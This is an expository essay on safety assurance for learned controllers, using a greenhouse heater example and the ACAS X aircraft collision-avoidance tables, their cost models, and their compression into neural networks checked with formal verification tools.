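# Tracing learned controllers back to explicit specifications for safety assurance

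## What a trace from specification to controller is

A controller is the component of a system that maps measurements to actions. Examples include a thermostat, the software that issues climb instructions to a pilot, and the software that sets the dose of an insulin pump. Engineers used to write all such software by hand. Now they often train a neural network instead, adjusting it automatically until its outputs are good enough. Safety engineers have to explain why a controller acts as it does, and training makes that hard. But some learned controllers start from a written specification, such as a cost model or a table of decisions. Their makers can keep that specification and may be able to base some or all of the safety argument on it.

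Two controllers that keep aircraft from colliding show why a trace matters. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) describes a kind of system whose designers model how encounters unfold and assign a penalty to each outcome. A computer then calculates the best advisory for every situation and stores the results in a large table. Suppose a pilot reports that the system alerts too late. An engineer can find the late alert in the table and trace it to the number in the model that produced it. Perhaps the penalty for alerting is too high, in which case the engineer lowers it and runs the calculation again. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) includes a lower alerting penalty among the changes that made network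 controllers provably safe.

*Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) examines a network that was trained to steer in a simulator, where it lost points for coming within 2,000 metres of another aircraft and gained points for returning to its route. The network had already flown in a controlled experiment with two real aeroplanes. Liu and colleagues analysed it with Marabou, a program that can check a property over whole ranges of inputs. At every approach angle they sampled, they found cases in which the aircraft could have kept its distance but the network let the gap close. The network also did not behave as expected in five of six typical encounters.

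Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of practice rather than to the scoring rule, which was explicit. The network had little practice at the edge of the permitted distance because the simulator seldom brought it there. They suggest using the failures as extra training examples or starting practice runs from them. Either may well work, but an engineer trying to correct the network has no table entry to look up, and no number to change whose effect on the action anyone could calculate beforehand.

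### The vocabulary, with a greenhouse

A greenhouse heater illustrates the terms. Each evening the owner reads the temperature at dusk and decides whether to heat overnight. Heating costs 10. If there is a frost while the heater is off, the seedlings die, which costs 400. Old records give the chance of frost for each temperature reading.

| Reading at dusk | Chance of frost | Expected cost, heater off | Cost, heater on | Cheaper action |
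|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 5% | 20 | 10 | heat |
| 3 °C | 2% | 8 | 10 | leave off |
| 4 °C | 1% | 4 | 10 | leave off |

The last column is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state the system can be in. The controller is the device that carries out the policy. The costs and probabilities form the specification, an explicit statement of what the controller must do. People can read, check and edit it separately from the device. A list of rules or a program can also be a specification.

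A description of this kind, with states, actions, costs and the probability that an action leads from one state to another, is a Markov decision process. The greenhouse owner faces a single decision. Where decisions follow one another, the cost of an action has to include what comes after it, and the best action *a* in a state *s* is the one that minimises

c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from s′ onwards. The simplest form of dynamic programming works backwards from the last step, computing V for every state in the model, including states that rarely occur.

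Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more reward. A heater could learn this way by experimenting over several winters, though some seedlings would die. It would need no written probabilities, but it would have little data on weather that was rare in those winters.

A neural network computes its output by multiplying its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adding up the products, and passing the sums through simple functions, usually in several layers. Training adjusts the weights.

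Compilation means producing a controller from a specification by a defined, repeatable procedure. Solving the greenhouse costs into a table is exact compilation, while training a network to reproduce that table is approximate compilation. Training the network is also distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another model, an algorithm or a table. A distilled controller can be traced back to a specification only if its source came from one. If engineers distil a small network from a large one that learned by trial and error, they can trace the small network only as far as the large one. Recompilation means editing the specification and running the procedure again, instead of patching the finished controller.

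### Traceability as safety engineers use it

Traceability, in safety engineering, is a set of documented links that people can follow from each requirement to the design, code and tests, and back. NASA's traceability rule, *SWE-052*, requires project managers to keep such links for their more critical software, and to link requirements to system hazards. At its simplest, a link is a comment above a function giving the number of the requirement that the function serves. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) uses that example and describes a trace as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument. A trace doesn't prove that the code is right, but it at least forces people to think about a justification.

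Following the links forwards exposes requirements that nothing implements. If "sound an alarm when the thermometer fails" leads to no code, somebody forgot to implement it. Following them backwards exposes code that no requirement calls for, such as a routine that switches the heater off at midnight. NASA calls such parts orphans and has the team decide whether each is necessary. If it is, they add the missing requirement. Auditors under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, are stricter and count extraneous code as a finding even when it works correctly (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). After delivery, the links also show which code and tests a changed requirement affects.

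The weights of a network do not fit into this scheme. Liu and colleagues' network has eight inputs, two layers of 64 nodes and one output. With every node connected to the next layer, that makes 8 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,672 weights. Even in a network this small, the same weight can contribute to the output in both a head-on encounter and an overtaking one. Training adjusted all the weights together to improve an overall score, so changing one to correct the head-on case will disturb other cases. No engineer chose its value with a particular requirement in mind. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls traceability objectives "irrelevant" here because layers, neurons and weights do not represent design choices. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise is a standard way to catch unrequested functions, but it doesn't help here because a network reaches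 100% too easily.

Zietsman also cites randomness as a reason, since many AI systems can return different outputs for the same input. That objection is weak for a controller with fixed weights and no random sampling, which normally returns the same action for the same measurements.

Aravantinos and Diehl explain that conventional developers refine a requirement into low-level requirements concrete enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Nobody has managed this for tasks such as recognising pedestrians in an image, which is why people train networks for them. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose tracing requirements to the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings instead. They add that the difficulty comes from the functions networks are suited to and is not particular to networks themselves.

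That qualification matters for controllers with a written source. In the greenhouse, the low-level requirements do exist, as the rows of the table. Cofer likewise places ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, among the applications where machine learning is unnecessary and only saves memory or computing time. In such cases engineers can trace from the specification to the table, and from the table to the network as a whole by comparing their outputs, but they still can't say what any one weight is for.

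### Three kinds of fault

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, supplies the logic for sorting out what can go wrong. Let R be what people want to be true of the world, E what is true of the world whatever the machine does, and S a description of the machine's behaviour at its boundary with the world. The design is sound if R follows from E and S together:

E, S ⊢ R

In the greenhouse, R is that the seedlings survive at a reasonable cost, E includes the frost records, and S is the table. Jackson uses "specification" only for S, but the greenhouse source also contains the probabilities and prices from which the table follows. A translation error occurs when the machine does not behave as S prescribes, a model error when E is false, and a specification error when the source specifies the wrong thing. All three can look the same from the outside, because each can leave the heater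 off on a cold night.

Suppose losing the seedlings also loses the owner a contract, so the true cost is 900. At 3 °C, leaving the heater off then has an expected cost of 2% of 900, or 18, and heating is cheaper. The controller did what the source specified, but the source contained the wrong cost. The owner can easily repair this specification error by changing 400 to 900, solving the table again and retraining any network that copies it.

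Suppose instead that the price of 400 was right, but the thermometer hangs near a warm wall, so frost occurs on 4% of nights with a reading of 3 °C, not 2%. The expected cost of leaving the heater off is then 16, and again the owner should heat. Once somebody notices this model error, they can fix it by changing the probability and recompiling. Until then, every recompilation reproduces the error, and comparisons between the network and the table show no discrepancy.

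With a translation error, the source contains nothing to correct. Suppose the table has "heat" at 2 °C but the network leaves the heater off. Running the same training again might remove the fault, leave it where it is or move it to another reading. The training procedure needs to change, perhaps by using a larger network or more examples around 2 °C, and it needs a check that rejects any network whose output differs from the table. The owner could also inflate the price of the seedlings until the network happened to switch the heater on at 2 °C, but then the source would contain a price that nobody believes. Recompilation also carries a risk, because each training run is a new translation. Even if the old network matched every row of the old table, the retrained network may not match the new one.

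Real failures divide in much the same way. Jackson attributes the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine's failures to fairly straightforward programming errors, and contrasts them with disasters in which the software satisfied its specification. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a case of the second kind. An aircraft must allow reverse thrust only while it is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense that directly, so in Easterbrook's example the designers have it enable reverse thrust if and only if sensors detect the wheels turning. They assume that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. In Warsaw in 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway, and reverse thrust would not engage. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died. Several factors contributed, but testing the software against its specification would not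 have revealed the faulty assumption about the wheels.

### The claim under test

The claim is that if engineers keep the source and check the translation, the safety argument can rest on the source. They could then examine a readable cost model or rule and apply their conclusions to a network that nobody can read.

A version of the claim has been proved for ordinary software. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* presents CompCert, which translates a large subset of the programming language C into code for a processor common in avionics. CompCert has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program prescribes, so safety properties proved for the source also hold for the compiled code. Leroy also describes an alternative in which engineers leave the compiler unproved, run a checker on each translation, and discard any translation the checker cannot confirm.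 The guarantee is just as strong if the checker itself is proved correct.

Learned controllers practically have to take the second route because training, unlike a verified compiler, has no correctness proof, so assurance depends entirely on the check. The check is trivial for a table with three rows but not for continuous measurements, since, as Julian and Kochenderfer point out, simulations cover only a finite number of encounters. Julian and colleagues trained a network on a collision-avoidance policy and found thousands of cases in which it gave unsafe advice.

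A departure from the source can also be lucky. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* shows an encounter in which *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018)

 has the network alerting seven seconds earlier than its source table, in time to avoid a near mid-air collision. An argument that rests on the source can take no credit for this, because nothing in the source accounts for the earlier alert. The sensible response is to ask whether the table should alert earlier too.

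The check also has to cover every step, including the translation a trained network usually goes through from the training software to the onboard computer. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) adds the error from this step to the network's own error. If the trained network is never off by more than e₁, and the onboard copy never differs from the network by more than e₂, the copy is never off by more than e₁ + e₂. Designers who tolerate a total error of R can therefore let the copy differ from the network by up to R − e₁. The same arithmetic would work with a specification table as the standard of correctness. But Valot and colleagues take their maximum over a test dataset, so the bound holds only for the inputs in that dataset. A small numerical error can also change which action is chosen when two actions score almost the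 same.

The claim requires both a checked translation and an adequate source, and checking the translation does not show that the source is adequate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, defines the guarantee in terms of a verifier that shows the system satisfies a safety specification with respect to a model of the world. The model should include every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. Whether it does so is an empirical question. Easterbrook observes that engineers can check a program against a precise specification objectively, perhaps even automatically, while two competent people may still disagree about whether the assumptions behind it are true. The greenhouse owner could prove that the network matches the table in every row and would still need to find out about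 the warm wall, most likely by comparing the predicted frosts with those that occurred.

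## An aircraft collision-avoidance table computed from a cost model

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a device that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The established version is TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), whose logic engineers wrote by hand. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they would pass too close, it selects a climb or descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds. Many other rules compensate for noisy sensors and for pilots who don't respond as assumed. These rules interact, so changing them is slow. Version 7.1 made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

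In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew obeyed an air traffic controller and descended as well. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS could have prevented the collision if it had detected the first crew's descent and reversed the second crew's advisory. Engineers later modified TCAS to handle that specific situation.

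In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed its central idea, that a computer should derive the logic from a model of encounters and a list of costs. The variant ACAS Xa gives vertical advice to pilots and is meant to replace TCAS II. ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and can also advise turns. Its horizontal table covers 120 million states and holds a score for each of five actions in every state: no advisory, or a left or right turn at one of two rates. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, describes that table and mentions a successful 2014 flight test of Xu on a NASA aircraft.

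### What the designers declare

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early version of the vertical logic. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) reconstructs it from that report and gives the details. A state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their two climb rates, the last advisory, what the pilot is doing, and the seconds left until the aircraft are at the same horizontal position. Each second, the intruder's climb rate changes by a small random amount, and so does the climb rate of the pilot's own aircraft until the pilot follows an advisory. A pilot who has just been told to climb or descend has a one-in-six chance of starting to comply in any given second, or one in five for the more urgent advisories.

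The model assigns its largest cost to a near mid-air collision, which means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. It assigns smaller costs to issuing an alert, strengthening it to a faster climb or descent, and reversing it from climb to descend or vice versa. It gives a small reward for ending an alert.

A separate model accounts for sensor noise. In flight, the system keeps a set of states the aircraft might be in, each with a probability, and averages the cost of each action over the set. A system that considered only the most likely state would give no alert whenever a safe state was slightly more probable than a dangerous one. The averaging is an approximation that assumes all uncertainty will disappear by the next decision. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that the method tends to fail on problems where some actions are valuable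 mainly because they reduce uncertainty.

### Computing the table backwards

Everything else is computation. Let k be the number of seconds until closest approach. At k = 0 a state costs the full collision price if the aircraft are too close, and nothing otherwise. For every earlier second, the computer applies the recursion named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Qₖ(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

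Vₖ(s) = the smallest Qₖ(s, a) over all actions a

Q is the score of one action in one state, and the other symbols mean the same as in the greenhouse example. The table stores the scores rather than just the best action because a real encounter nearly always falls between the states in the table. The system can interpolate between scores, but not between actions such as "climb" and "descend".

Suppose one decision remains. Without an alert the risk of collision is 3%, with one it is 1%, and a collision costs 1.

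| Cost of an alert | Expected cost, no alert | Expected cost, alert | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | alert |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04 | stay silent |

The alert removes two percentage points of risk, so raising its price above 0.02 and recomputing changes the advice.

Suppose an alert has a cost of 0.01 and, one second earlier, the intruder is equally likely to drift harmlessly away or to end up in the state just described, whose best score is 0.02. The expected cost of waiting is then half of 0.02, or 0.01. If an alert issued now would cut the collision risk to 0.5%, its expected cost would be 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015, so waiting is better. Because the score of 0.02 already accounts for everything that can happen later, the computer reaches this answer without following any encounter to its end.

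The calculation repeats this step for every state. Because heights and climb rates vary continuously, the designers first reduce each to a grid of values. The 2011 version has 21 values for each of the three quantities, 13 combinations of advisory and pilot behaviour, and 40 one-second steps, which gives about 4.8 million states. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that, although the model has more possible paths than there are particles in the universe, the optimisation took about ten minutes on a single thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

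Engineers can use the source to explain some of the resulting behaviour even when no rule in it specifies that behaviour. In a simplified table that Kochenderfer and colleagues published as an illustration, the system gives no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision. The pilot model behind that table assumed a response time of exactly five seconds, so a later alert would have no effect. When the designers allow for immediate responses, the alerting region extends towards the moment of collision. The same table also delays the alert when the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, because it may help to wait and see which one ends up higher. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS does not wait in this way.

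### Nine rebuilds in fifteen months

The first version, in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), assumed perfect knowledge of every position and speed, advisories that could never change once issued, and pilots who always responded in the same way. The 2011 report relaxed all three assumptions. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that logic optimised for a fixed pilot response can become less safe when pilots deviate from it. The designers corrected this model error by replacing the fixed response with a range of possible responses and optimising again.

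Holland and colleagues describe the longest published series of such corrections, which produced nine versions of the Xa logic in fifteen months. In each round, the team simulated the new table and TCAS on the same encounters and listed where the table did badly. The tuning team then looked for the cost terms that governed the unwanted behaviour, changed them and recomputed the table.

The first of the nine tables issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice to pilots ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The error was in the specification, which set the cost of a reversal too low. The team raised that cost and put an infinite cost on any second reversal in the same encounter. The last table issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

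One problem required a new term in the cost model as well as a change to an existing cost. The first three tables alerted less often than TCAS, but they issued more of the climb and descend commands that force a crew to change altitude. The team raised the general alert cost and added a term that raised the cost of an advisory the further it departed from the aircraft's current climb rate. The final table issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. It strengthened advisories 6% more often than TCAS because it tended to start with a mild advisory and strengthen it only if necessary.

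Approaches to parallel runways exposed a fault in the model. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS in these encounters, an increase of more than a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute the increase to the model, which did not explicitly represent parallel approaches. Aircraft descending side by side to neighbouring runways are close together but are not drifting at random. Raising the alert cost everywhere would have reduced these alerts, but it would also have reduced useful ones elsewhere. The designers instead made a separate table, ACAS Xo, for an aircraft that the crew selects during such procedures. The general table still covers all other traffic.

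By the end of the campaign, the simulated risk of a near mid-air collision with ACAS X was 1.48% of the risk with no system at all, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. The designers calculated these figures from millions of encounters generated by a statistical model of US airspace. Their figures for alerts come mainly from replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters, all of which had triggered a TCAS alert. These recordings exclude encounters in which only ACAS X would have alerted, so the comparison is probably biased in favor of ACAS X.

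### Formal analysis of the table

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability of a specified event from every state of a model, to find rare failures that simulation might miss. They checked their own reconstruction of the 2011 design because they did not have access to the version then under development. In the worst starting state, the chance of a near mid-air collision was about 7 in 10,000. It fell to about 2 in 100 million when they considered only pilots who obeyed every advisory immediately. Nearly all the risk in the model therefore came from slow or absent responses, so the assumptions about pilots are especially important.

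They also found a region of states just before a collision in which the table gives no advisory, and they trace this to the costs. The one-step example suggests that this happens once an alert can no longer reduce the expected cost of a collision by more than the cost of the alert itself. But a pilot may take the lack of an advisory to mean that there is no danger, and the model assigns no cost to misleading the pilot. This is a specification error, though apparently a minor one, since the chance of reaching such a state was at most 0.3% from any starting point.

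In one encounter, the table advised a climb for two seconds, withdrew the advice, and a second later advised a descent. Switching directly from climb to descend would have counted as a reversal, which had a higher cost than a new alert minus the reward for ending the old one. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou present this as a possible explanation and did not test it. If it is right, the table followed the cost model exactly, but the model did not fully capture the designers' wish to spare pilots contradictory commands.

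Von Essen and Giannakopoulou kept the costs unchanged and recomputed the table with more values for height and climb rate, expecting it to become safer. The finer tables had significantly more near mid-air collisions and significantly fewer alerts, even though their better total scores showed that they optimized the costs more accurately. The coarse grid had introduced a translation error that made the system more cautious than its costs required. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou then searched for new costs to suit the finer grids and obtained tables whose collision probability was about 15% lower than that of the original. Anyone who changes the grid therefore has to tune the costs again.

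Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, analysed run 13, a development version of Xa, together with members of the development effort. They worked out, without using the designers' costs or probabilities, the positions and speeds from which following each advisory rules out a near mid-air collision. They proved these safe regions correct with a theorem prover, assuming that both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course and that the intruder also keeps a constant climb rate. They then compared the regions with the advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points in the table, leaving out only one recently added advisory for encounters with several intruders.

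With a pilot delay of three seconds, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advice was not provably safe but another available advisory was. The other 97.7% can't all be counted as safe, because they include points from which no advisory could guarantee safety. The 2.3% is also not a probability of failure, because the grid gives extremely rare encounters the same weight as common ones, and the comparison assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, while the real system can correct its advice a second later.

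*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) removed that last assumption and accepted any first advisory that a later one could still make safe. The number of counterexamples fell from around 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million (at most about 0.14% of the grid), depending on how quickly and how sharply the pilot was assumed to manoeuvre. In one remaining case, two aircraft are descending 300 feet apart in height, and the table advises a crew already descending at 2,000 feet per minute to keep descending. An early climb would have got the aircraft clear, but the fastest descent the table can command, 2,500 feet per minute, does not.

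In one fault from run 13, a climbing aircraft is 1,200 feet below an intruder descending towards it. If both continued, they would swap heights and pass roughly 1,000 feet apart. The table advises the pilot not to climb, so the aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder descends into it. Jeannin and colleagues report that inspection of the table revealed a major cause, which was inaccurate estimates of the time until the aircraft meet horizontally. This looks like a translation error, because for two aircraft on straight courses the correct time can be calculated from their distance and closing speed, but a poor model of horizontal motion could have had the same effect. The development team, which had independently found a very similar case by simulation, began improving the timing estimates in response.

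Most of the counterexamples have no such diagnosis, and some are not faults. The designers accept a small risk now in exchange for fewer unnecessary alerts, and rely on a stronger advisory later if the situation gets worse. The proofs do not account for unnecessary alerts. A counterexample also identifies only a place in the table, where each score combines every cost and probability that could matter over the following seconds. Finding the number responsible usually means changing a candidate, recomputing the table and checking whether the counterexample remains. For the two descending aircraft, the cause might be a cost that favours mild advisories or a model that assigns a high probability to the intruder levelling off.

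Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because it covers only the grid points. Between those points the system interpolates the stored scores, and an action can come out best in the middle of a cell even though it is best at none of the corners. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is near or when it has to coordinate with another aircraft's system. One proposal in the 2015 paper is to build the proved safe regions into the cost model, by giving a prohibitive cost to any advisory outside its safe region and then optimising the table again.

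### Whether the cost model is the specification

Engineers can read, check and edit the cost model separately from the table, so it counts as a specification. It is less clear whether the model records what the designers want. According to von Essen and Giannakopoulou, the designers chose the 2011 costs by intuition about the relative importance of different outcomes. In the later campaign, they changed the costs until the behaviour met a set of goals. One goal was that ACAS X should do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. Engineers can find the reasons for the cost assigned to a reversal in simulation results and pilots' objections.

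The infinite cost of a second reversal acts as a prohibition, although read literally it ranks reversing twice as worse than colliding. The prohibition is sensible if repeated reversals mostly confuse pilots. But a reviewer who had only the cost list could not tell whether the cost was set to reflect a judgement about harm or to fix a problem in an earlier table. The experiment with finer grids raises a similar problem, because some of the system's caution depended on grid resolution, which looks like a technical detail.

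Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos propose from the start that engineers should try different costs and examine the resulting behaviour in simulation. They argue that stating measures of performance and modelling aircraft is much easier than writing robust rules for every encounter, and that computers are better than people at reasoning about the improbable sequences of events that lead to collisions. They also ask the development community to examine the model thoroughly because it has so much influence on the logic. Manufacturers also have fewer opportunities to make translation errors, because they receive a standard table and write very little code themselves.

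This is a convincing case for preferring ACAS X to TCAS, which also depended on testing and had rules that were much harder to change. But it does not show that the cost model is a sufficient specification. A safety argument based on the model also needs the performance goals, the encounters used for tuning, the grid, and a record of why each cost changed. Without these, a later engineer could lower a cost that looked strange and bring back the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

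Von Essen and Giannakopoulou propose an algorithm that puts more of the intention in writing. It starts from targets, such as a maximum collision probability and a maximum alert rate, and searches for costs that produce a table meeting them. In their trials, it always either found such a table or proved that none existed. Because the algorithm derives the costs, people can debate the targets directly. The targets still have to be right, and they cover only what someone thought to measure. For example, ten reversals in 21 seconds would probably not have stood out in an average collision rate.

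*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a certification argument for neural-network versions of ACAS Xu that treats the finished table, rather than the cost model behind it, as the formal specification. Under this argument, a bad advisory in the table counts as correct.

### Standards and status in 2026

RTCA and EUROCAE, the industry bodies that write the technical standards regulators rely on for avionics, have jointly published standards for the two main variants, ACAS Xa (DO-385/ED-256) and ACAS Xu (DO-386/ED-275). In 2026 Christensen and colleagues still describe ACAS X as the future replacement for TCAS II, and they name memory as a significant obstacle. The uncompressed output of the optimisation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after being reduced about 180-fold, the horizontal Xu table exceeds two gigabytes, while recent flight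 management computers from one major supplier have 512 megabytes. Engineers began training neural networks to reproduce the table because of this memory shortage.

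## The collision-avoidance table compressed into neural networks

The designers of ACAS Xu shrank its horizontal table by dropping states in regions where the scores vary smoothly, but it still held 600 million numbers and took up more than two gigabytes. Modern hardware can easily hold that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a version that would run on older computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* gives the target size as under 120 megabytes.

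Conventional compression was inadequate. Julian and colleagues tried shrinking the table by using its symmetries, since an intruder on the left mirrors one on the right. The most accurate compressed table changed the best advisory in 0.34% of states but was 813 megabytes. The smallest was 173 megabytes but changed the best advisory in 11.6% of states. A neural network needed 600,000 numbers, a thousandth as many as the original table, and took up 2.4 megabytes. It changed the best advisory in about 2% of states.

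### Training on the table's scores

The first network, from 2016, had one input for each quantity that defines a state: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It output a score for each of the five advisories. The training program ran batches of table states through the network, compared the outputs with the stored scores, and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the error. It went through the whole table 1,200 times in four days.

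The network learned from every entry in the table that served as its specification, whereas most networks learn from only a sample of the inputs they will receive. Engineers could therefore compare the network with the table at every grid point. A disagreement of 2% amounts to about 2.4 million states.

The usual measure of error in training is the squared difference between the output and the correct value. It suits this table badly because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly the same score. For example, the table might give a weak left turn a score of 5.0 and a strong left turn a score of 5.2, in which case the weak turn is selected because its score is lower.

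| | Weak left | Strong left | Advice | Squared error | Asymmetric error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 5.0 | 5.2 | weak left | | |
| Network A | 5.2 | 5.1 | strong left | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 | 20 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.85 |
| Network B | 4.6 | 5.6 | weak left | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |

Network A would score better under an ordinary loss, even though it gives the wrong advice. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the squared error whenever the network overestimates the cost of the best advisory or underestimates the cost of another one. The factors of 20 and 5 in the example are invented, but Julian and colleagues also made the factor for the best advisory four times larger, because every state has one best advisory and four others. The asymmetric loss raised the share of the table's turn advisories that the network reproduced from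 72–74% to 90–94%. The overall agreement of 98% is higher because the table advises no turn in most states.

The network has to output the advisories' scores because ACAS Xu averages them over the positions an intruder might be in and combines them when there are several intruders. Training the network to name only the best advisory would have been simpler, but it would not have provided those scores.

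### Forty-five networks and two repairs

The single network took about 50 times as long as looking up the table. An encounter can involve up to 30 intruders, which means hundreds of evaluations every second. The designers therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Only one runs for any given state, and it takes the five remaining quantities as inputs. In the version other researchers have studied most, each network has six layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights. The set is slightly faster than the table.

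*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that the first set of small networks performed clearly worse than the table in 10 million simulated encounters.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| First 45 networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| After the first repair | 1.56 | 4.4% |
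| After both repairs | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The first problem came from a penalty in the table for ending an alert while the two aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet. The penalty begins abruptly at that boundary, but a network's output varies continuously, so the networks smoothed out the jump and also got scores wrong elsewhere. The designers removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the networks' outputs with a short formula. This part of the controller is traceable in the conventional way again, because an engineer can point to the formula that implements it.

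The second problem appeared when the designers tried to tune the system. ACAS Xu adjusts the stored scores in flight with "online costs", one of which penalizes ending a strong turn too early. Applying this cost to the table enlarged the region with strong turns, as intended, but applying it to the networks changed the region much less. The asymmetric loss had made the networks overstate the gap between the best advisory and the others, so a small extra cost could no longer change which advisory came out best. The designers retrained the networks, taking the best advisory from the table after the online costs had been added.

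This matters for recompilation because the margins between advisories are part of what the table specifies, and engineers rely on them whenever they change a cost. If a test compared only the chosen advisories, an error in the margins would go unnoticed until someone changed a cost and saw too little effect.

Each small network took about two hours to retrain, and four graphics processors could produce a full set in a day. The designers had already done this once. When they found that the table too often withdrew an alert and then reissued it, they corrected the table and trained the small networks on the new version. Julian and colleagues had earlier considered a future approach in which a network would learn its strategy directly by reinforcement learning. That would avoid the slow work of computing and thinning a table, but it would also leave engineers with no table to compare the network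 with.

### A network that did better than its table

The large 2016 network already outperformed its table in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, with 18% fewer near mid-air collisions, fewer alerts and fewer reversals. Julian and colleagues attribute this to smoothing. Between grid points, the table uses the nearest point's scores, so its advice changes in jumps, while the network's scores change gradually. That may explain the early alert described earlier, which avoided a near mid-air collision. Julian and colleagues caution that their encounters were mostly near misses, and that earlier alerts often mean more unnecessary ones. A broader set of encounters might not show the same reduction in alerts.

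If the table is the specification, the early alert is a translation error that happened to help. It may not be an error if the specification is the cost model, because the thinned-out table only approximates what that model implies. Engineers could check by looking up the same encounter in the original table of hundreds of gigabytes. If that table also alerts early, the network has restored something that the thinning removed, and the alert traces back to the cost model. Otherwise, the improvement was luck. Smoothing does not justify the network's disagreement with the table at 2% of grid points, since the table needs no rounding there.

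The 18% reduction is also an average, so the network could prevent many collisions and still cause a few that would not have happened without it.

### Proving properties with Reluplex

Simulations cannot prove that a network never gives a certain kind of bad advice, no matter how many are run. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that could prove such claims for networks ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. The team, which included Julian and Kochenderfer, tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

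Each hidden unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which units are on (positive) and which are off (zero), the network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods solve easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to try one by one.

To check a property, an engineer specifies a range of inputs and the opposite of the desired output, and Reluplex searches that range for an input that produces such an output. Any such input is a counterexample. If Reluplex shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including those between grid points. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a classic method for solving linear problems. It lets units temporarily hold values that violate the on/off rule, repairs them one at a time,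 and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after a unit has needed five repairs.

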